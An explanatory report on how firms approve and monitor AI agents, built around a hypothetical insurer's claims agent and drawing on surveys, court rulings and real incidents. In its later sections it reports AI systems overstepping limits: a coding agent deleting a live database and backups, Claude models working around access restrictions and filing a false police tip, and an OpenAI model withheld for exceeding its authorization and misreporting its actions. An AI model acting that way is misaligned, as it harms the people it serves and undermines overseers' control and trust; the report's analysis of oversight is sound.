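The example insurer now has its test results and has capped what the claims agent can pay out in a day. Someone has to decide whether that is enough to release the agent to customers. By this stage the project has a budget, a supplier and probably a launch date, so refusing will disappoint several colleagues. Anyone who refuses will also struggle to prove that the decision was right, because nobody will see whether the agent would have failed.

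### Approving against known concerns

In surveys published in 2026, many decision-makers reported that AI had gone ahead despite doubts, or without the review their firm required. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) describes a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers by TrendAI, the company's AI security business. According to Shadow AI Watch, Sapio Research ran the survey in 23 countries. Of the respondents, 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said their organisation had overridden them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. That could mean one in seven of all respondents (about 530 people) or of those who felt pressured (about 350).

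Trend Micro sells AI security software, and "felt pressured" could mean anything from an impatient email to a direct order. Some of those who felt pressured may have refused. But anyone who approved a system despite worrying about it knew about the risk. Rachel Jin, who heads TrendAI, likewise said organisations are "not lacking awareness of risk".

In March, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a poll of 500 leaders, director level and above, at American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. It found that 85% of their organisations put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology evolved, while 15% put "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment" first. The question had no option for a firm that tests properly for severe failures and then launches, so the 85% probably includes some careful firms. More worryingly, the leaders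 reported that 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight, and 78% said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks.

In September, EY (2026) released another survey, of 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% said their organisation had bypassed its process for an urgent deployment, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The 47% figure also doesn't distinguish companies that bypassed their process once from those that do so every month. The true share may be higher, because respondents can report only the cases they know about.

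EY sells advice and assurance on AI, and nobody checked the answers in any of these surveys. If the answers are roughly right, they point to incentives more than mistaken beliefs, because the respondents knew about the concerns or the missing reviews. Competition also played a part, since some respondents cited it.

The bypassed reviews are weaker evidence of this than the overridden concerns. An executive who is certain that the agent works may skip the review because she expects it to find nothing, which could be overconfidence. Her expectation would probably be wrong. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that among organisations in the September survey that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Firms may save such reviews for their riskiest projects, though, and the figure doesn't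 show how serious the problems were.

### How doubts fade on the way up

Executives may be more confident than the people who work with the systems. The security company Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States in May 2026. Among the Americans, 29% of top executives and vice-presidents said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of mid-level practitioners, according to Compare the Cloud's *Executives Say AI Risk Is Under Control*. In Britain the figures were 18% and 11%. If each group had about 150 people, the British gap could be due to chance, but the American gap almost certainly isn't.

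Heimdal's survey is some of the most direct evidence that executives are too confident, but nobody measured whether the risks were under control. Practitioners may instead be too pessimistic because they see every small fault. Most of the American executives (71%) didn't claim to have AI risk under control. Heimdal used an online survey platform, so some of the respondents counted as executives may not be executives.

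EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries and found that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other leaders were, so confidence doesn't simply rise with rank. In a second survey of 975 executives later that year, EY asked them to match the right controls to five AI risks. Only 12% of the executives answered correctly, as did 11% of the chief risk officers, according to GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*. The respondents held 11 roles, so there were perhaps 90 chief risk officers, of whom about ten passed. EY wrote the questions and chose the correct answers. The result suggests that many executives know too little about AI controls, but it doesn't show overconfidence, because EY didn't ask them how well they thought they had done.

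A board can also become too confident when managers leave the caveats out of a test report as they pass it up. Suppose the insurer's tester writes that the agent handled 300 deadline conversations without a mistake. The tester adds that the error rate is therefore probably below 1%, which could still mean five wrong deadlines a month. The project manager shortens this to "no mistakes in 300 conversations". The head of claims reports that the agent passed its deadline tests, and the board sees a green light on a slide. Nobody has lied, but the directors never learn that five customers a month could each lose $20,000.

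People also hold back bad news on purpose. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, after the expression "keeping mum". The losses compound at each level of management. If four managers in turn each pass on 70% of the doubts and 95% of the good news that reach them, the board will hear 24% of the doubts and 81% of the good news.

The directors in this example sincerely believe the agent is safe, so a survey would find overconfidence on the board but none among the testers. The directors are mistaken because of incentives lower in the firm, and training them to be humbler wouldn't fix that. Sending them the tester's original page would help more, as would letting the tester answer their questions without the project manager in the room.

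### What human reviewers catch

Firms often answer doubts about an AI system by promising that a person will check its work. If the insurer's staff spent three minutes checking each of the 50,000 monthly conversations, they would need 2,500 hours a month, or about 17 full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, that would cost $1.8 million a year, nearly all of the $2 million the agent might save. A proper check against the policy took 15 minutes in the pilot. At that rate, the insurer would need 83 reviewers, more than the 55 people it would need to handle every conversation without the agent.

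So the reviewers will have to work quickly, and quick reviewers miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Physicians reviewing the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed false statements about as often as omissions. Claims staff might do better with deadlines, which they can look up. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch natural ones.

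Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch a third of the agent's mistakes. Overpayments and wrong deadlines together cost $110,000 a month, so reviewing every conversation would prevent about $37,000 of losses but cost $150,000. Even perfect reviewers would cost more than they saved. Reviewing only the 500 deadline conversations would cost $1,500 and prevent about $33,000 of losses, but more than three customers a month would still get a wrong deadline. Having staff handle these conversations themselves, for $5,000, would be better. For review to work, reviewers must also check each answer before the customer reads it, which makes the customer wait.

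Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in 100 did. A reviewer who reads a seventeenth of the insurer's conversations would come across a wrong deadline about once every three and a half months.

Reviewers also check less when they trust the system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it is hard to help human judges who know an AI system is usually right. *Counting the Bandages* tested the effect of trust with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that 3% of drafts contained errors, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate of 30%, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures reached the client.

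People may not react the same way, particularly since the model's instructions stated what each check would cost it. But if they do, a project manager who tells the review team that the agent is 99.9% accurate weakens the safeguard. *Counting the Bandages* also cites Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that removing misleading background information restored the ability of AI code reviewers to find errors, whereas warning them about it did not. The insurer could therefore leave the agent's accuracy out of the reviewers' briefing. It could also plant a few known errors each week and count how many the reviewers find.

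A company may also have a policy of human review that its staff mostly don't follow. In a survey by the research company Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). A manager who promises human review in an approval paper may sincerely overestimate how much reviewers catch, or may just need an entry for the "safeguards" section. If she keeps making the promise after seeing a measured catch rate of one in three, sincere overestimation no longer explains it.

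### Who pays when the agent is wrong

When the insurer's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that a deadline has passed, the customer loses $20,000 and the insurer saves $20,000. Suppose the agent makes five of these errors a month and one of the five customers complains successfully. The insurer pays that customer's claim plus $5,000 in costs, but keeps the $80,000 it owed the other four. It ends the month $75,000 better off than if the agent had made no mistakes.

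Few executives would choose to save money by giving customers wrong deadlines, but the monthly accounts will show the result as lower spending on claims. The insurer loses its own money on overpayments, so a finance department that looks only at the insurer's costs will want to fix those first, although the wrong deadlines do ten times as much harm. Each successful complaint would have to cost the insurer $80,000 on top of the claim to cancel out its gain from four customers who never complained.

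Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights on the airline's website after a grandmother died. The site's chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

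Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

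Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would apply easily to the insurer's agent, and the insurer would have little hope of blaming the software. An award of C$812 won't change how a large airline tests a chatbot, though, unless many customers sue. Moffatt also had a screenshot and knew the chatbot had been wrong because the airline had refused the refund, whereas a policyholder who believes the deadline has passed has no reason to complain.

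The supplier usually pays little, because software contracts commonly cap its liability, often at a year's fees. If the insurer pays its supplier $600,000 a year, under such a cap it can recover at most half of the $1.2 million that wrong deadlines cost that year, and only if it can show that the supplier was at fault. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Consumers will be able to claim from manufacturers for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as an unpaid insurance claim.

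Some insurers have also started to exclude AI losses from the policies they sell to firms. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. That cover is mainly for injury and property damage, so the example insurer, which also buys insurance against its own mistakes, should check its professional liability policy first.

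An insurance exclusion can make a firm more careful, because the firm has to bear the excluded losses itself. It does nothing to discourage losses that fall on customers who never claim. Executives may also not know about the exclusion if nobody has read the renewal documents since the AI agent went live. In that case, they underestimate the firm's losses because of an oversight that has little to do with vanity.

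In 2025 Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover that pays out if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. An insurer like this has a reason to demand good tests before release, but being insured might also make customers careless. In a simulation by Yuan and colleagues, insurance cut the average number of bankruptcies among 300 firms from 4.33 to 1.33, but the researchers held carelessness constant, so the result doesn't show which effect is stronger.

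### What the law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems duties that directly affect approval. They must follow the developer's instructions, keep logs, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Some must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, giving firms more time to prepare. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of home insurance claims. If the example insurer operated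 in Europe, its agent would probably fall outside these duties, even though its decisions can leave a family without a roof.

In the United States, the most detailed guidance on who should be able to challenge a model came from bank supervisors. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers lack the incentive to challenge a model if their bonuses depend on its launch, and they lack the influence if all they can do is write a memo.

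The agencies replaced this model-risk guidance in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. American banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their general duties, but a risk officer who wants to stop an AI agent can no longer cite the guidance as plainly applying to it.

American insurers answer to state regulators. Many states have adopted a 2023 bulletin by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the rules against unfair claims practices. APRA has also threatened Australian insurers with enforcement. For the example insurer, these ordinary duties matter more than any law about AI, because rejecting valid claims is unlawful whether a person or an AI agent does it.

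### Rules that let someone refuse

A careful firm can change who decides, and on what terms, without waiting for the law, starting by naming one owner for each system. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% of decision-makers said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. If the IT department, the claims department and the supplier all approve the insurer's agent, each may assume that another has checked the deadlines. The owner should be someone who runs the affected business, here the head of claims. She should have to sign a statement listing the agent's known failures and the losses she accepts, including losses to customers.

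The owner should also decide what the agent may approve. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. Of these, 41% said AI agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had what EY considers full control over their agents (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026).

The insurer should write down its stop conditions before launch, as it does its pass mark. Suppose it will tolerate one wrong deadline a month on average and decides that the agent must stop answering deadline questions after giving three wrong deadlines in a month. An agent that meets the standard would still trigger the rule by chance in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. An agent that averages five such errors a month would trigger it in the first month 88% of the time. Both percentages hold only if someone finds the errors.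 The insurer should also name the person who switches the agent off and let them do it without asking permission.

Someone outside the project also needs the power to refuse the release. In EY's March poll, 50% of the technology leaders said their heads of AI governance or ethics could halt even high-priority or revenue-generating projects on their own authority, while 42% said halting one required the board or the chief executive. Under the second arrangement, projects launch by default, because a risk officer has to interrupt a busy chief executive to stop one. The insurer could reverse this by requiring the risk officer's signature for release. The chief executive could still overrule her, but would have to give the board written reasons, which would make overruling awkward except in an emergency.

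Reviewers may have the formal power to refuse a release but be unable to use it in practice. Neely suggests asking when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. If none ever has, the reviewers have probably learned not to object. The insurer could also hold back part of the head of claims' bonus until the agent has run for a year, and reduce it for losses to customers as well as to the firm. A further benefit is that the insurer would have to look for those losses.

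These reviews take time. In mid-2026, OneTrust, which sells governance software, surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue. According to EconoTimes' article on governance reviews, 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. A company with dozens of projects could easily have one such case, and reviews are meant to slow down bad projects. More seriously, 33% had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. A slow review can therefore leave a firm with more unassessed AI than a quick one would.

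Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the system. In the earlier example, the agent had a 70% chance of saving $2 million a year and a 30% chance of failing at a cost of $15 million. A month's delay forgoes about $167,000 in savings if the agent is good, so its expected cost is about $117,000. Since the expected loss from failure is $4.5 million, a month-long review pays for itself if it catches 3% of bad agents.

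The same review would be wasteful for a tool that drafts minutes of internal meetings. If the tool saves $10,000 a month and has a 10% chance of failing at a cost of $20,000, a month's delay costs $9,000 on average and can prevent at most $2,000 of losses. The insurer could let departments approve such tools themselves with a one-page form, and keep the risk officer's time for systems that pay money or turn customers away. It should also give her a deadline for her reviews. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective.

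A risk officer can be too cautious for the same reason a sponsor is too hasty. If the firm blames her for every failure but never for missed savings, she will refuse good systems. She should therefore put each refusal in writing and state what evidence would change her mind. The insurer could then review her refusals each year alongside the sponsors' forecasts.

### A release that a developer refused

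Refusals rarely become public, but one did in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's decision differs from the insurer's because OpenAI is a developer, but it held the model back despite strong rivals and a planned launch date.

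The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons for the decision. She said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that internal tests had also found more deception than in the previous model, including cases where the model didn't accurately disclose its actions. These failures would matter a great deal to a company deploying the model. At an insurer, for example, an agent that pays claims without authority and then misreports what it did would get past many of the company's checks.

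The case shows that a firm facing intense competition can refuse to release a nearly finished product, so competition doesn't make rushed releases inevitable. It doesn't show how often OpenAI refuses, or whether a safety officer could have stopped the release without the chief executive's support. Jain gave reasons for the decision but no standard that an outsider could check.

OpenAI may also have had selfish reasons to be careful. It was already under scrutiny because one of its models had accessed Australia's health system database, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders earlier that month in calling for slower development. Another bad release would have been unusually embarrassing. If that influenced the decision, it supports the view that firms take more care when they expect a failure to hurt them.

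Refusing the release seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A developer with another model on the way can drop one more easily than an insurer that has bought a single agent and already moved its claims staff to other jobs. The insurer should therefore decide whether to approve the agent before it reassigns the staff it would need if it refused.

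## Watching the system after release: how failures are found or missed

Once the head of claims has signed the release, the example insurer's agent starts work, probably with some failures that testing missed. Customer complaints could lead the insurer to correct a hasty decision by repairing the agent or switching it off, but they reveal only the failures that customers notice and bother to report, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot. The insurer has to look for the other failures itself, and APRA found that few large financial firms monitored their AI continuously.

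### What a random sample finds

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 1,000, or 50 a month. Staff read a random 2% of conversations, which is 1,000 a month, at a cost of $15,000. On average, this sample contains one serious mistake, but in 37% of months (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) it contains none. In those months the claims department would report no serious mistakes, although 50 customers had received a seriously wrong answer or payment.

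| Failure rate | Failures a month | Average number in a 2% sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 90% |

With a sample of this size, a manager will also be slow to find out that the agent has got worse. If an update doubles the failures from 50 to 100 a month, each month's sample will have a 59% chance of containing two or more of them. But that chance was already 26% before the update, so a manager who sees two failures can't tell whether anything has changed. Six months of samples would usually be enough to tell, but by then there would have been 300 extra failures.

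At five failures a month, the sample would take about ten months on average to include the first one. If each cost a customer $20,000, as a wrong deadline does, customers would have lost about $1 million by then. The insurer can pass deadline questions to staff, but it can't do the same with questions that lead to a rare failure nobody has thought of.

Software can help staff find more failures without reading more conversations. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The insurer could similarly flag conversations in which the agent refuses a claim, mentions a date or pays the same account twice. If the filter flagged 2% of conversations, staff would still read 1,000 a month, but if those included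 60% of the 50 failures, they would see 30 failures instead of one.

The insurer can also compare two separate checks to estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose the filter leads staff to 30 failures in a month, while complaints reveal ten, six of which are among the 30. The filter therefore found 60% of the failures that customers complained about. If it found the same share of all failures, there were about 50. The two checks together found 34, so about 16 escaped both. This estimate is probably too low, because both checks are likely to find the same obvious failures.

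### Near misses and moving standards

Staff who see a failure may still learn the wrong lesson from it, particularly if it did no harm. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, in which only chance prevented a failure. They asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or been a near miss. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In another experiment, all participants read the same data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and made riskier choices.

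People seem to do this with their own property too. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their flood insurance lapse. But how people interpret a near miss matters. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

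At the insurer, a near miss might occur when a customer receives a wrong deadline, mentions it to a friend who works in insurance, and phones back. A claims handler reopens the claim and marks the case as resolved. If only one in five customers with a wrong deadline phones back, that call suggests that about four other such customers didn't.

A near miss is partly good news when a safeguard worked as intended, because it would probably work again. For example, the agent might pay a claim twice and staff might cancel the second payment during the 24-hour hold. The insurer should therefore record what prevented the harm in each near miss, and count the case as a failure if it was luck.

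A long run of luck can also change what an organisation considers acceptable. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen hot gas damage these seals on earlier flights. They added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996; new edition 2015).

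Vaughan first suspected deliberate wrongdoing but found that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her. Engineers and managers believed it was safe to fly because of their analysis of the damage and the success of later missions. Each review compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. The successful flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle programme had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last, and by the rule of three, that many safe returns can't rule out a failure rate of about 12%.

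The insurer could let its standards slip in the same way. If it raises its limit on wrong payments by 25% every three months, each time because the last increase did no visible harm, the limit will be about six times as high after two years. To prevent this, the insurer can compare each month's failures with the limit the head of claims originally approved.

Normalisation of deviance fits the explanation that executives hold mistaken beliefs, since the people at NASA sincerely thought the shuttle was safe. But they formed that belief at work, from a series of lucky results. A firm could choose cautious managers and give them accurate information when an AI system is released, and they could still be overconfident two years later.

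### Why firms keep a failing system

Even a firm that knows its system is failing may keep it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play an executive who chose which of two divisions should receive research money. Some then learned that their choice had done badly. In the next round, these students gave that division more money than did students who were told that someone else had made the same bad choice. So the person who approved the insurer's agent may be the wrong one to decide whether to keep it.

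Suppose the insurer spent $3 million installing the agent and finds a year later that, with customers' losses included, the agent does $500,000 more harm than good each year. The $3 million is gone whatever the insurer does next, so it should stop using the agent unless it can fix the problem. Someone will still argue that stopping would waste the $3 million.

Wang's study of technology fashions suggests that a bad first year isn't always a reason to stop. If a $200,000 repair would turn the insurer's annual loss into a $1 million gain, the insurer should pay for the repair. It could also ask whether a new head of claims, with no part in the original decision, would choose the agent on today's evidence.

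Losing the staff who used to do the work is a different problem, because replacing them is a future cost that executives should count when deciding whether to switch the agent off. If the insurer would need three months to hire and train 55 people, it may have to keep a faulty agent running in the meantime. Its executives would be right to hesitate, but they created the difficulty by letting all the staff go before finding out how the agent performed.

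### Four failures and how firms noticed them

In 2018, Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes to renovate and resell through a programme called Zillow Offers. The business assumed that Zillow could forecast what a home would sell for months later. By 2021 it had tested its forecasts on real purchases for three years, which is more testing than most AI systems get. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow could see whether a forecast was right when the home sold, but it was buying about three homes for each one it sold. It lost about $304 million on the programme that quarter, after paying more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

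In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a renovation backlog and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later, it announced plans to close Zillow Offers, sell 7,000 homes and cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in Zillow Group's announcement (2021) that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

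Barton's statement comes close to describing overprecision, because he blames the spread of outcomes more than the average forecast. But he gave this explanation after the event, and his company might prefer to blame the market. To test it, a researcher would need the ranges that Zillow's forecasters gave before the company bought the homes.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff's union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

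Even the expected reduction looks too small to justify the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, so 2,000 fewer calls would save that much time only if each call took about 51 minutes. The bank may also have been counting other savings. It is unclear what it had tested beyond the number of calls.

The staff answering the phones noticed the problem first. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes the bank's managers offering overtime and moving team leaders onto the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. It apologised to the staff and let them stay, move to another role or leave.

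The union has an interest in showing that AI can't replace its members, but the bank's admission supports its main claim. The case shows a bad staffing forecast, but not that the bot gave customers wrong answers. The bank could reverse the cuts within weeks because the staff were still available. A year later, many would have found other jobs.

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's models. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna also paused hiring for more than a year. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that people do. By May he was saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025).

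Klarna had assumed that it could cut costs this far without making its service noticeably worse. The assistant's conversation count measured how much work it did but not how well. Siemiatkowski didn't explain how Klarna discovered the decline or say how much it cost. His February statement looks like an overestimate, but his later explanation suggests that Klarna measured the wrong thing. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so both statements may have been aimed partly at investors.

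Klarna still relies heavily on AI but has added people for the conversations where quality matters most, so newspapers overstated the change when they called it a reversal. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna began trying out remote human agents it could call on when needed, and that Siemiatkowski promised customers could always reach a person. Klarna described the trial as "not a step back from automation" in a statement quoted in Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. By early 2026, Klarna put the AI assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

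PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to founder Jeremy Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in staging, a separate area for testing changes, where a mistake should have done little damage.

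PocketOS had assumed that its AI coding agent couldn't reach the live data. But the agent's access token, a digital key, had broad permissions, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The hosting company, Railway, also allowed a single command to delete everything without confirmation. The failure was obvious because the service went down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Staff then rebuilt what they could by hand.

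Most of this account comes from Crane, who blames his suppliers more than his own company. Whoever was at fault, someone could have found the danger beforehand by checking what the token could delete and trying to restore a backup. Monitoring wouldn't have helped, because no reviewer can react within nine seconds.

These firms noticed problems sooner when the failure interrupted their own work. PocketOS lost its service, and Commonwealth Bank had to pay overtime. Klarna's customers received worse service while its costs fell, and more than a year passed before its chief executive publicly acknowledged the problem. An insurer whose agent rejects valid claims is in a similar position, because the agent's failures make its accounts look better.

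### A failure that an AI developer missed

Even Anthropic, which studies how its own models misbehave, took more than two months to notice that one had sent false information to the police. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

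The police incident happened during an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report's text in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used its form to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

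Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had the tip in their records but didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

It was partly luck that the tip did little harm. The police website's system marked it as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but it still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

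*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case the company had described. This is only a start, because catching known cases is easier than catching new ones. Rijo also notes that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred.

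Anthropic's expertise still helped. It found the tip only because it had kept logs from July and had people to search them. The example insurer could easily make the same mistake in its instructions, since no list of forbidden actions covers everything an agent might do. The insurer also has far fewer people to look for the consequences.

### Why incident reports need a denominator

A board can't use cases like these to estimate how likely its own system is to fail, because failures make the news far more often than uneventful use does. An OECD incident database lists the PocketOS failure as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but it doesn't count the companies whose coding agents had no such failure that month. If 20 companies report a similar failure, the board can't tell whether 100 companies or 100,000 were using such agents.

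The choice of denominator can therefore greatly change a failure rate. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents in 481 million transcripts amount to one in 120 million. Its original search found three in about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. The second rate is about 2,500 times as high because the first includes a vast number of transcripts in which such an incident was much less likely. Neither rate describes an agent that handles insurance claims, but a firm whose agent has internet access would learn more from the second.

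A tiny failure rate can also add up to many failures. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne cites Anthropic's published finding that Claude Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs). If each of the insurer's conversations takes ten completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean 50 incidents a month. The real rate could be far lower, and the figure comes from Anthropic's own use, where the tasks and restrictions are different.

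The insurer should ask its supplier how many conversations of each type other customers' agents have handled, how many failures those customers found, and how they looked for them. A count of three incidents is of little use if nobody checked more than a handful of conversations.

### What to log, what to sample, and when to stop

For each conversation, the insurer should log the customer's messages, the agent's replies, the policy documents it consulted, the model version, and every payment or change to a record. The log of payments should come from the payments system, because the agent's account may be wrong. After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent involved wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. This confession is poor evidence of what caused the failure, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of its actions even when the explanation is wrong.

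The insurer should link these logs to what happened later, such as a complaint or a reopened claim. It also needs to hear from customers who gave up. Suppose 2,000 conversations a month end with a customer dropping a claim, and staff phone 100 of those customers at random. If five had valid claims, the agent may be turning away about 100 such customers a month. With a sample this small, the true figure could be between about 30 and 230, but even 30 would justify a larger check.

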